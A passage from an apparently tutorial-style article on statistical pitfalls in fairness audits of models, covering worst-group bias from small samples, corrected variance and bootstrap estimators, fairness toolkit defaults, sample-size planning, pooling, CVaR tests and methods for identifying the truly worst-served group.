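If a model's true error rate is 10 percent in every group, an auditor who tests 20 groups of 50 people should expect the worst group's measured error rate to be about 18 percent. Testing 500 people per group reduces the excess from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5, while testing 100 groups of 50 raises it to 10.6, so the number of groups matters less than their size. These figures use a normal approximation, which slightly understates the excess because error counts in small groups are skewed towards high values. An exact calculation gives 18.5 percent for 20 groups of 50 and 21.9 percent for 100 groups of 50.

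An error of this size can determine whether a model passes an audit. If a regulator required every group's measured error rate to be at most 15 percent, this model would fail about 93 percent of the time with 20 groups of 50. Cozzi, Perotti and colleagues (2025) call comparing a single estimate with a fixed threshold "statistically brittle".

Noise widens the max-min gap at both ends, because it tends to make the lowest result too low and the highest too high. In the first row the expected gap is about 16 points, although the true gap is zero. Noise also lowers impact ratios. Suppose a hiring tool has a true selection rate of 30 percent for each of ten groups of 100 applicants. The highest measured rate will be around 37 percent and the lowest around 23, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.62, so a tool that treats the groups equally would usually fall short of four fifths.

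The population-weighted average does not have this bias. It is as likely to be slightly low as slightly high, and its standard error for the 1,000 people in the first row is just under one percentage point. An auditor who publishes both figures would therefore typically report an average of 10 percent and a worst-group value of 18 percent, and readers would mistake the difference for unfairness.

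The winner's curse is greatest when many groups have true rates close to the highest, and it shrinks when one group fares much worse than the others. If 20 groups each have 50 members, 19 with a true rate of 10 percent and one with 20 percent, the expected worst-group value is about 22 percent, less than 2 points above the worst group's true rate. In the three-group example at the start, the bias under model 1 is practically zero because subgroup C's 20 percent was so far above the other two rates that noise could not plausibly push either one past it.

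### How noisy a small group is

Subgroups as small as fifty people are not unusual. In *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, a paper on models that predict student performance, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025) cite an earlier study with 831 white students and four Native American students. They simulated a model that had the same 10 percent chance of misjudging each person, then measured the difference in false positive rates between one target group and everyone else. When the target group had 10 of the 1,000 people, the middle 90 percent of the simulated differences ran from −11.5 to +18.8 percentage points. For a group of 500 in a dataset of 10,000, the range was −1.9 to +2.8 points.

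False negative rates could be far noisier. Where only 5 percent of people were actual positives, differences for a group of 10 ranged from −12 to +90 points. Such a group often contains only one actual positive, and if the model misclassifies that person, the group's false negative rate is 100 percent.

These differences can be positive or negative, so a small group named in advance can look better treated than it is as easily as worse. Taking the maximum over many small groups tends to select a group whose error makes its treatment look worse than it is.

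### Why attributes with more categories look more unfair

An audit has a fixed number of people, so dividing them into more groups makes each group smaller. The next table shows four ways to divide 1,000 people into equal groups. The true error rate is again 10 percent for everybody.

| Attribute | Groups | People per group | Expected worst-group value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 500 | 10.8% |
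| Race | 5 | 200 | 12.5% |
| Age band | 8 | 125 | 13.8% |
| Race and age band | 40 | 25 | 23.0% |

All of the differences in the last column come from sampling error, but someone reading it would conclude that the model discriminates more by age than by sex, and most of all against some combination of race and age. This complicates the case for intersectional audits. Earlier examples showed that combining attributes can reveal a badly served group that single attributes hide, but it also raises the worst-group value when no such group exists.

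Unequal group sizes can also raise the expected worst-group value. If 1,000 people fall into one group of 990 and one of 10, the expected worst-group value is nearly 14 percent, higher than for five equal groups. An attribute with few categories can therefore look more unfair than one with many if one of the few is tiny.

### Testing the usual measures

Lum and colleagues tested how far this problem extends beyond the maximum by examining six summary measures: the max-min gap, the ratio of highest to lowest, the largest deviation from the mean, the mean absolute deviation, the variance and the generalised entropy index. They had found five of these in research papers or software, and added the variance, which they had not seen anyone use for this purpose, because its bias has a simple formula.

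The researchers simulated about 5,000 people split into equal-sized groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. They spaced the groups' true performance evenly between a lower limit and 90 percent, and changed the lower limit to make the true differences large, small or zero. They then drew each group's measured performance at random, computed all six measures from it and compared the results with the values computed from the true performance, averaging over 1,000 repetitions.

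All six measures were too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. The researchers give the example of a company that measures its model's fairness across 15 age groups and across 40 languages. Even if the true differences were the same for both attributes, the company would tend to conclude that its model was less fair across languages. The researchers attribute the steady growth in bias to their equal group sizes. Dickerson, Dilkina and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out*, omit this qualification when they summarise a talk by Lum as showing that measured bias increases with the number of groups.

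An exaggerated disparity can lead a company to do harm in two ways. The company may retrain its model under a fairness constraint it did not need and make the model less accurate for every group, or it may stop auditing the small groups that cause the noise.

### Correcting the variance

For the variance, Lum and colleagues could calculate the bias exactly. Let σₖ be the standard error of subgroup k's result, and assume that the sampling errors of different groups are independent. The sum of squared deviations can be written as

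Σ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² = Σ Yₖ² − K Ȳ².

On average, Yₖ² equals μₖ² + σₖ², because the noise adds its own variance. In the same way, Ȳ² averages μ̄² + Σσₖ²/K², where μ̄ is the mean of the true rates. Substituting both and dividing by K − 1 gives

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ².

Sampling noise raises the expected measured variance between groups by the average squared standard error of the group results. For example, if 20 groups of 50 examples each all have a true rate of 10 percent, the true variance between groups is 0, but the expected measured variance is 18 squared percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.2 points.

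The remedy is to estimate each group's standard error from the data and subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and it later became popular for combining the results of separate studies. In the three-group example, it lowers model 1's variance only from 76 to 75 but model 2's from 2.3 to 1.7, which means that more than a quarter of the apparent inequality under model 2 was noise.

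The correction works less well for very small groups. The subtraction can give a negative number, which a variance cannot be, so Lum and colleagues replace negative results with zero. The estimate is unbiased only without this replacement. The usual estimate of a squared standard error, Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ, is also too low on average, by a tenth for a group of 10. For a group of one, it is always zero, so the correction removes none of the noise from the group that has the most.

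### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

An auditor also needs a confidence interval around the summary measure. A popular way to get one is the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples from the data already collected. From each group of n people, the computer draws n at random with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the summary measure on the resampled groups and repeats the process many times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

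For measures of inequality, this procedure counts the noise twice. The original sample has already scattered the groups' measured rates around the true ones. The bootstrap treats those scattered rates as the truth and scatters them again. Lum and colleagues calculate that a resampled rate has a variance of

2μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ − μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ²,

almost double the variance of the original estimate. In the example of 20 equal groups, the variance across groups in a resample averages about 36 squared points, although the true variance is 0 and the original sample averages 18. Subtracting the average squared standard error once still leaves about 18.

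Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both layers of noise from every resample. Writing Y* for the resampled rate, it replaces the squared standard error with

2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n².

The researchers tested this by simulating 100 groups with 5,000 people in total. The groups either had 50 people each or ranged in size from 10 to 90 people. Their true performance was either 80 percent for every group or spread evenly from 10 to 90 percent. The table shows how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true variance over 1,000 repetitions.

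| True performance | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model performed equally well on all groups, the ordinary bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, so an auditor using them would have reported a statistically significant disparity every time. The double-corrected intervals contained the true variance close to 95 percent of the time when performance differed between groups, and more than 99 percent of the time when it did not. The rate is probably higher in the second case because variance cannot be negative, so an interval can miss zero only by being too high.

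The worst-group value has the same problem. In the example of 20 groups of 50, the measured worst-group value averages about 18 percent, and the resampled value averages about 21 percent. An interval built from those resamples would almost never extend down to the true 10 percent.

### A disparity that disappears in census data

Lum and colleagues then applied their estimator to the Adult dataset, the 1994 census records of 48,842 people that they had split into 40 subgroups. They trained a standard classifier on 70 percent of the records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right for 87.3 percent of the people in the remaining records.

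The groups in the test data varied greatly in size. White people made up 86 percent of the data, while the category for American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9 percent, or roughly 130 people. The oldest of the eight age bands, from 86 to 95, made up 0.1 percent, or about 15 people. The true positive rate is based on even fewer people, because it counts only those who actually earned more than $50,000.

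For this rate, the uncorrected bootstrap intervals for the variance across racial groups and across age bands both excluded zero. An auditor relying on them would have reported a large disparity with high confidence. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the apparent disparity was no longer statistically significant.

That result does not show that the classifier treats the groups equally. The smallest groups have so few people that the interval could include zero even if the classifier served one of them much worse. Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity does not guarantee a fair system. When race and age are combined, many of the 40 subgroups contain only one person, and the correction cannot work properly for those subgroups.

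### Why there is no similar correction for the maximum

The corrected variance still measures only spread, so it cannot replace the worst-group value. Suppose 99 groups have an error rate of 10 percent and one has 40 percent. The variance is about 9 squared percentage points, or a typical spread of 3 points. It would be nearly the same if half of the 100 groups had an error rate of 7 percent and half had 13 percent. An auditor who reported only the variance could not tell a model that does much worse on one group from one with modest differences everywhere.

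Subtracting a fixed amount from the worst-group value doesn't work, because the amount by which it overstates the true worst rate depends on the groups' true rates, which are unknown. For 20 groups of 50, the excess is about 8 points if all the groups have the same error rate, but less than 2 if one group has twice the error rate of the rest. Subtracting 8 points in the second case would turn an expected 22 percent into 14, well below the true 20, and hide a real failure. Two better approaches are to compute intervals that account for the selection of the worst group, and to use pooling, which improves a small group's estimate with information from the others.

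### What fairness toolkits report

Most auditors rely on existing software, so its defaults matter. In Fairlearn, the main tool for comparing groups returns the highest and lowest raw group results, and the largest difference and smallest ratio between two groups. It adds confidence intervals only if the user specifies a number of bootstrap samples.

Even that option is fairly recent. In 2022, Lum and colleagues observed that neither Fairlearn nor LinkedIn's LiFT toolkit gave any uncertainty for its summary measures. Fairlearn's release notes for *v0.10.0* announce the bootstrap, and piwheels' release list, *fairlearn*, dates that version to December 2023. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* describes the ordinary method, which computes each figure on every resample and takes the requested percentiles. This method applies neither of the two corrections, so its interval for the highest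 group result or the max-min gap will be too high when groups are small and similar.

The same guide warns that overlapping intervals do not prove two groups equal. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* strongly suggests reporting the number of people in every combined group. Fairlearn's page on common metrics says that as groups become finer, some are more likely to fail a fairness test by chance. But a user who copies the worst-group value into a report will not see these warnings beside it.

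Aequitas, another open-source toolkit, labels each group fair or unfair. According to DSSG's *Understanding Output*, it divides a group's result by that of a reference group and, with the threshold set at 20 percent, calls any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 fair. This rule does not adjust for group size. Suppose the reference group has an error rate of exactly 10 percent and another group of 50 people has the same true rate. The second group passes only if the model misjudges four, five or six of its members, so it would be labeled unfair 48 percent of the time. A group of 500 would be labeled unfair about 9 percent of the time.

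Reporting the mean difference between groups instead of the maximum reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Oracle's *Fairness*, the documentation for a Python package, describes measures that compare each subgroup with the rest of the population and report the mean difference by default, with the maximum as an option. For 20 equal groups of 50, the expected mean difference is about 3.5 points and the expected maximum is about 9, though both should be zero. The mean is too high because the package takes the absolute value of each difference, so positive and negative errors don't cancel out. Averaging would also dilute a real failure in a single group.

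Google's *Fairness Indicators*, a TensorFlow tool, draws a bar for each group and shows its difference from a chosen baseline, with optional confidence intervals based on 20 bootstrap samples. It does not automatically report a worst-group value, but a reader who looks for the tallest bar is still picking the highest of many noisy results.

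## Getting usable estimates for small groups

The most direct remedy for a noisy group result is to test more people in that group, so an auditor should work out how many are needed before collecting data. When a group is too small, the auditor can borrow information from other groups or ask a less detailed question.

### Power and sample size

Power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. Suppose a model misjudges 10 percent of people overall. An auditor tests 50 members of one group and flags the group if the model misjudges at least 10 of them. If the group's true error rate is also 10 percent, the auditor will still flag it by chance 2.5 percent of the time. If its true rate is 20 percent, the auditor will flag it 56 percent of the time and miss the doubled error rate the other 44 percent. With 200 members and a similarly strict threshold of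 30 errors, the power rises to 97 percent.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for comparing two groups:

n = ( (1.96 + 0.84) × (s₁ + s₂) / d )².

Here n is the total number of people, d is the gap the auditor wants to detect, and s is √(p(1 − p)) for a group with selection rate p. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at the usual 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent.

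One example is a model that uses US census survey data to predict whether a person has a high income. It predicts a high income for 34.8 percent of Black people and 44.0 percent of white people. The values of s are 0.476 and 0.496, and d is 0.093, so the audit needs about 855 people. The gap in true positive rates is larger, at 11 points, but detecting it takes 1,379 people because only those who actually have high incomes count towards it. Detecting a 3-point gap in true negative rates takes 6,540 people.

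The figure of 855 applies when the auditor can choose how many people to test from each group, in this case nearly equal numbers. Black people made up 6.6 percent of the test data. By the same method, a random sample with that share would need about 3,400 people, about 220 of them Black.

The auditor also needs more people to test whether the gap exceeds a tolerated size than to test whether there is any gap. In this case, d is the expected gap minus the tolerated gap. With a tolerance of 5 points, d is 0.043 in the selection rate example, and the auditor needs about 4,000 people.

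The test above assumes that a model is fair unless the data show otherwise, so an audit with too small a sample will usually clear even an unfair model. Singh and colleagues consider this assumption suitable for external audits, where a positive finding means the model is unfair. They suggest that internal auditors might instead assume the model is unfair, so that a company has to collect enough data to show that it is fair.

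### Tests that adapt to group size

Many audits skip this calculation and flag any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 10 points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the threshold with a significance test. They measure the gap between a group's selection rate and everyone else's, and count the people the model selected and rejected inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a large-sample interval,

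gap ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

and flag the group if the interval excludes zero.

If any count is below 30, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian test. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible value is before seeing the data, and then uses the data to update it. They use a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible. A computer draws many combinations from the updated distribution and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95 percent of these gaps form the interval. In the invented hiring table, the tool recommended only 10 of 100 Black women, so the Bayesian test applies. The resulting interval puts their selection rate roughly 24 to 36 percentage points below everyone else's.

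Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage, which Ferrara and colleagues call a resolution limit. If a model rejects 90 percent of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the test can detect that the model treats it worse. Even a model that treated the group like everyone else would reject all 35 members about one time in 40, since 0.9 to the power 35 is about 0.025. This is a serious problem for hiring tools, which often reject most applicants.

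The limit is less severe when the model rejects fewer people. In a group of 10, the test needs nine rejections if the model rejects half of everyone, eight if it rejects 40 percent, and six if it rejects 30 percent.

That last figure shows a weakness in the Bayesian test. If a model rejects 30 percent of every group, chance alone will produce six or more rejections among 10 people 4.7 percent of the time, and no rejections 2.8 percent of the time. The test flags both results, so its false alarm rate is about 7.5 percent instead of 5 percent. Ferrara and colleagues describe the Bayesian intervals as calibrated for any sample size, but a flat prior guarantees calibration only on average across all possible rates, not for each one.

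One study compared its statistical test with a fixed threshold of 10 points on two standard datasets, COMPAS, which covers reoffending by criminal defendants, and the Adult census data. It trained a classifier on each of 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test data, and examined groups defined by race, age and sex. In one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the threshold in roughly half of the splits, but the statistical test never found a violation. In one large Adult group, the statistical test detected a gap that stayed under 10 points. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the two methods disagree.

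Ferrara and colleagues do not correct for testing many groups. The COMPAS categories produce about 80 groups, counting single attributes, pairs and triples. If the test for each group has a 5 percent false alarm rate, a perfectly fair model would be flagged for about four groups on average. An auditor who reports the worst group needs simultaneous bounds, which hold for all the groups at once and are wider than intervals computed separately for each group.

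In very large groups, the test has the opposite problem. Because it checks whether the gap is exactly zero, it would flag a difference of a single percentage point between two groups of 100,000 people each. Singh and colleagues avoid this by building a tolerance into their test.

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, argue that auditors should publish the interval around a measured gap as well as the verdict on bias. An interval that includes zero may be narrow, which suggests that any gap is small, or too wide to show whether there is a substantial gap. Their example is a model that predicts whether students will graduate, with data on 3,630 students. The false positive rate was 6.3 points higher for women than for men, but the interval ran from −2.8 to +15.3 points. It was this wide because the false positive rate depends only on students who dropped out, and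 the test set included only about 210 women and 210 men who had.

They also recommend using at least two metrics, because some are much noisier than others in small groups. One of the noisier ones is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The researchers simulated a model with an AUC of 0.6 for everybody and measured the difference in AUC between a group of 10 people and the other 990. The middle 90 percent of the differences ran from −0.56 to +0.40 when 10 percent of people were positive cases, and from −0.23 to +0.29 when 40 percent were.

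For groups that cannot be enlarged, Choi and colleagues suggest the bootstrap. This is doubtful advice for very small groups, because if a model made no errors on 10 people, every resample of those 10 will also contain no errors. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested bootstrap intervals on hospital data and found that they contained the true value much less often than they should. They instead estimated one variance from all the groups together and divided it by each group's size. The resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

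### Where to spend the samples

An auditor with a fixed budget has to decide how many people to test from each group. The best allocation depends on what the auditor wants to estimate, so Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, rejects both testing equal numbers and matching each group's share of the population as general rules.

In the invented example below, the model's error rate is 5 percent for the majority, which is 90 percent of the population, and 20 percent for the minority. The auditor can test 1,000 people. The last three columns give standard errors in percentage points.

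| Majority / minority tested | Population-weighted average | Gap between groups | Minority's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 (proportional) | 0.77 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 831 / 169 (best for the average) | 0.75 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 500 / 500 (equal) | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 353 / 647 (best for the gap) | 1.06 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 / 900 | 1.97 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Proportional sampling is nearly ideal for estimating the average but gives a very poor estimate of the worst-group value. Shifting 400 places in the sample from the majority to the minority more than halves the standard error of the minority's rate and raises the standard error of the average by only 0.13 points. For the gap, Singh and colleagues recommend allocating the sample in proportion to s, so that more people are drawn from the group whose results vary more. That group is the minority here but could be the majority in another audit.

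Cousins illustrates the worst-group case with two groups whose true benefits from a system are 1 and 10. An auditor who wants to find the lower benefit needs a precise estimate for the first group. An estimate for the second group only needs to be within 9 of the true value, because that is enough to show that this group is not the worse off.

Between the average and the worst case lies a family of summary measures called power means:

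M = ( Σ wₖYₖᵖ )^(1/p),

where wₖ is group k's share of the population and Yₖ is its error rate. With p = 1, this is the population-weighted average, and as p grows it approaches the worst-group value. Cousins estimates how much one more person from group k would narrow the uncertainty about M:

value of one more person ≈ ( wₖεₖ / 2nₖ ) × ( Yₖ / M )^(p − 1),

where εₖ is the current margin of error and nₖ is the number already tested. Another person is worth more if the group is large, poorly measured or, when p is above 1, badly served.

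The choice of summary measure also determines whom the auditor should test. Suppose the auditor in the example has tested 100 people from each group and has the same margin of error for both. With p = 1, testing one more person from the majority is worth nine times as much as testing one more from the minority. With p = 3, testing one more person from the minority is worth 1.8 times as much as testing one more from the majority, and with p = 5 it is worth 28 times as much.

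Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so Cousins's algorithm starts with a small sample from every group. It then repeatedly samples another batch from the group where doing so would reduce the uncertainty most for its cost, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. Checking the results after each batch increases the chance of a false conclusion, so the algorithm divides the permitted error probability among the groups and stages. A simpler option is a pilot study, which Singh and colleagues suggest for estimating s. They warn that using the pilot's results to plan the main study can bias the final estimate unless the auditor properly combines the data from both studies.

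Auditors of generative models can choose group sizes freely because they write the prompts. Collecting more data about people is harder, and Choi and colleagues point out that it can mean more surveillance and less privacy for marginalised groups.

### Pooling

An auditor who cannot test more members of a group can still learn something about it from the results for other groups. If 19 groups have error rates near 10 percent and a 20th group, with only a few members, has a measured rate of 24 percent, its true rate is probably somewhere in between. Pooling uses a formula to estimate that rate by combining the small group's result with the results for the other groups.

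Suppose the groups' true rates μₖ vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and group k's measured rate Yₖ has standard error σₖ. The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the group's own result and the mean,

bYₖ + (1 − b)μ,

where b is between 0 and 1. Its expected squared error, averaged over groups, is

b²σₖ² + (1 − b)²τ².

The first term comes from noise in the group's own result and the second from treating the group as typical. The sum is smallest when

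b = τ² / (τ² + σₖ²).

Suppose the mean error rate is 10 percent and the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, so τ² = 16. A group of 50 has a squared standard error of about 18, so b = 16/(16 + 18) = 0.47. If the model misjudges 12 of the 50, the measured rate is 24 percent and the pooled estimate is 10 + 0.47 × 14 = 16.6 percent. For groups of this size, pooling reduces the typical error of the estimate from 4.2 points to 2.9. For a group of 500 with the same measured rate, b is 0.90 and the estimate is 22.6 percent, so the estimate for a large group stays close to its measured rate.

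The auditor can estimate τ² with the corrected variance that Lum and colleagues use. Pooling with this estimate partly corrects the winner's curse. In the earlier example of 20 groups of 50 with identical true rates, the estimate of τ² will usually be close to zero, so the pooled rates will be close to the true 10 percent.

Bayesian models give almost the same answer. The prior in the example is equivalent to about 55 imaginary people with an error rate of 10 percent, or 5.5 errors. Adding them to the 12 errors among 50 real people gives 17.5/105, or 16.7 percent. The flat prior in the test by Ferrara and colleagues adds one imaginary selected person and one imaginary rejected person to each group. This pulls the estimated selection rates of small groups towards 50 percent regardless of the results for other groups, so it does not pool data across groups. According to Ferrara and colleagues,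 Foulds and colleagues applied a similar Bayesian model to intersectional groups in 2020, but still used a threshold to decide which groups a model treated unfairly.

Simple pooling pulls every group towards the same mean. Herlihy and colleagues use structured regression to pull each group towards the result that its attributes predict. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then draw on the results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The method fits the group results by minimising

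Σ (predicted result − Yₖ)² / σₖ² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the effects).

The model includes an effect for each race, age band and sex, for each combined group, and for other features such as the number of recent hospital visits. With λ = 0, the effects for the combined groups reproduce the raw results exactly. A very large λ removes every effect and leaves only an overall mean. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

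They tested this on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The full data had nearly 74,000 admissions, so they treated the results on it as the truth and drew samples of 5,000 to imitate an audit. They divided patients by race, age and sex into 32 groups. In one sample, eight groups had fewer than 10 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

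Across six metrics and 20 samples, structured regression was substantially more accurate than separate group results, with the greatest improvement in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simple pooling formulas, one of them much like the one derived above, were about as accurate, so most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from pooling rather than the regression. The regression's advantage is its established method for calculating confidence intervals; the researchers knew of no standard method for the simple formulas.

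### When a group really is different

Pooling improves accuracy on average across groups, but it can still give a bad estimate for one of them. In the earlier example of 20 groups of 50, suppose one group's true error rate is 20 percent and the others' is 10. The variance between the true rates is only 5, so b is about 0.21 and the pooled estimate for the badly served group averages about 12.5 percent. Pooling therefore understates that group's rate by more than 7 points, whereas the raw worst-group value overstates the true worst rate by less than 2. An auditor who published only the pooled figures would hide how badly the model serves that group. With 500 people in each group, the pooled estimate would average about 17 percent, so the understatement is greatest when groups are small, which is also when pooling is most useful.

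Herlihy and colleagues saw the same effect in data on five commercial speech recognition systems. The raw word error rate (transcription mistakes divided by words spoken) was highest for Black men and lowest for white women. Structured regression moved both estimates towards the mean. We can't tell whether this made them more or less accurate, because the true rates are unknown.

One response is to test whether the pattern that pooling assumes fits the data. A goodness-of-fit test compares a simpler regression with a more detailed one and checks whether the extra terms improve the fit by more than chance would. To check for a problem specific to Black women, for example, an auditor can fit separate effects for race and gender, then add terms for their combinations. If the added terms improve the fit significantly, the simpler pattern is wrong.

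In the speech data, the result depends on whether clips or speakers are treated as the independent observations. The dataset has 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence of an effect specific to combinations of race and gender. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the results. The second analysis is more credible because clips from one speaker tend to have similar error rates. The researchers stress that it doesn't prove there is no combined effect.

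In the diabetes data, adding race, age and sex improved the fit for selection rates, false positive rates and accuracy, even after accounting for clinical features. For false negative rates, the test detected no differences between groups. Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to small samples and warn against reading it as evidence of equal performance.

They also tried the method on artificial outcomes whose causes they knew. It found a combined effect of age and race where they had built one in, and none where the two effects only added up. But it also found a strong combined effect in a dataset where only the number of diagnoses affected the outcome.

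Fit tests are a weak safeguard for a single small group. In the example of 20 groups of 50, a test for any difference between the groups would detect the one group whose error rate was doubled only about one time in five. A test of that group alone would detect it 56 percent of the time, but only an auditor who had named the group in advance could rely on that figure. It is safer to publish both the raw and pooled results, along with the group's size. If the raw rate is 24 percent and the pooled rate is 16.6 percent, a reader can see that the model may serve the group badly and that 50 people are not enough to be sure.

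### Averaging over the worst groups

Auditors can also average over several of the worst groups instead of using only the single worst. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues do this in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure of extreme losses from finance. Each group's gap is the distance between its result and the average result. CVaR is the average gap among the worst groups, and the auditor chooses what share of groups to include. With 100 equally weighted groups and a share of 10 percent, it is the mean of the ten largest gaps. A share of 100 percent gives the average gap across all groups, and a share that covers only one group gives the largest gap.

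Averaging the raw results of the worst groups does little to remove the winner's curse. In the example of 20 groups of 50, all with a true rate of 10 percent, the expected average for the worst two groups is 16.9 percent, only a point below that for the worst group alone. For the worst five, it is still 15.2 percent.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for a disparity without estimating each group's result. Write Δₖ for group k's gap, wₖ for its weight and q for the chosen share. The variance between groups is Σ wₖΔₖ², and it satisfies

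variance between groups ≥ q × CVaR².

This holds because the worst groups have a total weight of q, and the mean of their squared gaps is at least the square of their mean gap. A large CVaR therefore implies a large variance, so the auditor only has to test the variance.

Estimating the variance requires the square of each group's true rate. Because squared measured rates are too high on average, the researchers use pairs of people instead. If the model misjudges s of the m people tested in a group, the share of pairs in which it misjudges both is

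s(s − 1) / ( m(m − 1) ).

This equals the square of the true rate on average, even when m is only 2. A single group's estimate is extremely noisy, but the noise tends to cancel out over thousands of groups.

Testing CVaR instead of the largest gap can require far fewer people when there are very many groups. To distinguish a largest gap of zero from one of at least ε, any test on a random sample needs a number of people proportional to K/ε², where K is the number of groups. For CVaR, with ε and q fixed, the number grows at most with the square root of K, so quadrupling the number of groups at most about doubles the number of people needed, instead of quadrupling it.

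A different sampling plan makes the number of people needed independent of K. The auditor picks groups at random, with probability proportional to their weight, and tests two people from each. The number of people needed is then at most proportional to 1/(ε⁴q²).

That guarantee applies only if no group has a weight above a small constant times ε⁴. For a gap of 10 points, ε⁴ is 0.0001, so the audit must cover more than 10,000 groups, and the guarantee doesn't apply to an audit of 40. The formula's requirement is also high, since with q at 10 percent, 1/(ε⁴q²) is a million before multiplying by an unknown constant. The method is meant for audits that combine so many attributes that most groups will never have more than a few members in the data.

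Averaging over the worst-off groups weakens the guarantee for any one group. If one of 100 equal-sized groups has a gap of 30 points and the others have almost none, the average over the worst ten (the CVaR) is only about 3 points. The test distinguishes a CVaR of zero from one of at least ε, so with ε set at 5 points it may well miss this group. When the test does find a disparity, it does not identify which groups are affected.

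## Testing and naming the worst group

A reader of an audit may want to know three things: the true error rate of the group that looked worst in the sample, the true error rate of the group that is actually worst, and which group that is. With unlimited data, the group that looked worst would be the worst, and its measured error rate would be its true one. In a small sample, the two groups can differ, and a method for answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

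### When the wrong group comes out worst

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 15 percent in one group of 400 people and 10 percent in each of 19 groups of 50. The large group is the true worst group, and suppose its measured rate is also exactly 15 percent. A small group will look worse if the model misjudges at least 8 of its 50 members, which is 16 percent. Each small group has a 0.12 probability of this. The probability that it happens in none of the 19 is 0.88 to the power 19, or about 0.08, so about 92 percent of the time at least one small group will look worse than the true worst group.

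The large group's measured rate also varies, with a standard error of 1.8 points. With this variation included, the true worst group has the worst measured rate in only about one audit in seven.

In a typical audit of this model, the group with the highest observed error rate is a small one with 9 errors, a rate of 18 percent. Its true error rate is only 10 percent, the same as that of 18 other groups. The true worst group has 400 people and a true error rate of 15 percent. A company that acted on the report would work on the small group and neglect the 400 people it serves worst. If every group had 600 people, the true worst group would have the highest observed error rate in about 95 percent of audits.

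### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to choose the worst group on one half of the data and measure its error rate on the other half. Chance errors that made the group look bad in the first half do not affect the second, so the new estimate is unbiased and an ordinary confidence interval works. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review methods for answering questions chosen after seeing the data in *Inference conditional on selection*. They point out that splitting allows any method of choosing, including unrecorded, informal exploration.

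Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. Suppose there are 20 groups of 50 people and the true rate is 10 percent in every group. The second half then has 25 people from the chosen group, so the standard error rises from 4.2 to 6 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval extends about 12 points each way.

Splitting the data gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate for whichever group the auditor picks, but it makes the auditor more likely to pick the wrong one. If one of the 20 groups has a true error rate of 20 percent and the others 10 percent, the auditor correctly identifies the worst group about 58 percent of the time with the full data, but only 38 percent with half. In the displacement example, the auditor would choose using 200 people from the large group and 25 from each small one. If the large group again had a measured error rate of 15 percent, a small group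 would displace it as the worst more than 99 percent of the time.

### Dividing the error level by the number of groups

If an auditor computes a separate 95 percent interval for each of 20 non-overlapping groups, the chance that at least one interval misses its group's true rate is 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the groups, so each interval has a 5/20 = 0.25 percent chance of missing, and the chance that any of the 20 misses is at most 5 percent. With these simultaneous intervals, the auditor can look at every result, pick the worst group and still rely on its interval.

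The price is easiest to see in a group of 50 with 9 errors. The simple formula gives a corrected lower limit of

18 − 2.81 × 5.4 ≈ 3 percent,

where 5.4 is the standard error at the measured rate and 2.81 replaces the usual 1.64 for a one-sided limit. An exact binomial calculation gives about 6 percent. Both limits are well below 10 percent, so if the model's average error rate is 10 percent, the result does not show that this group fares worse than average.

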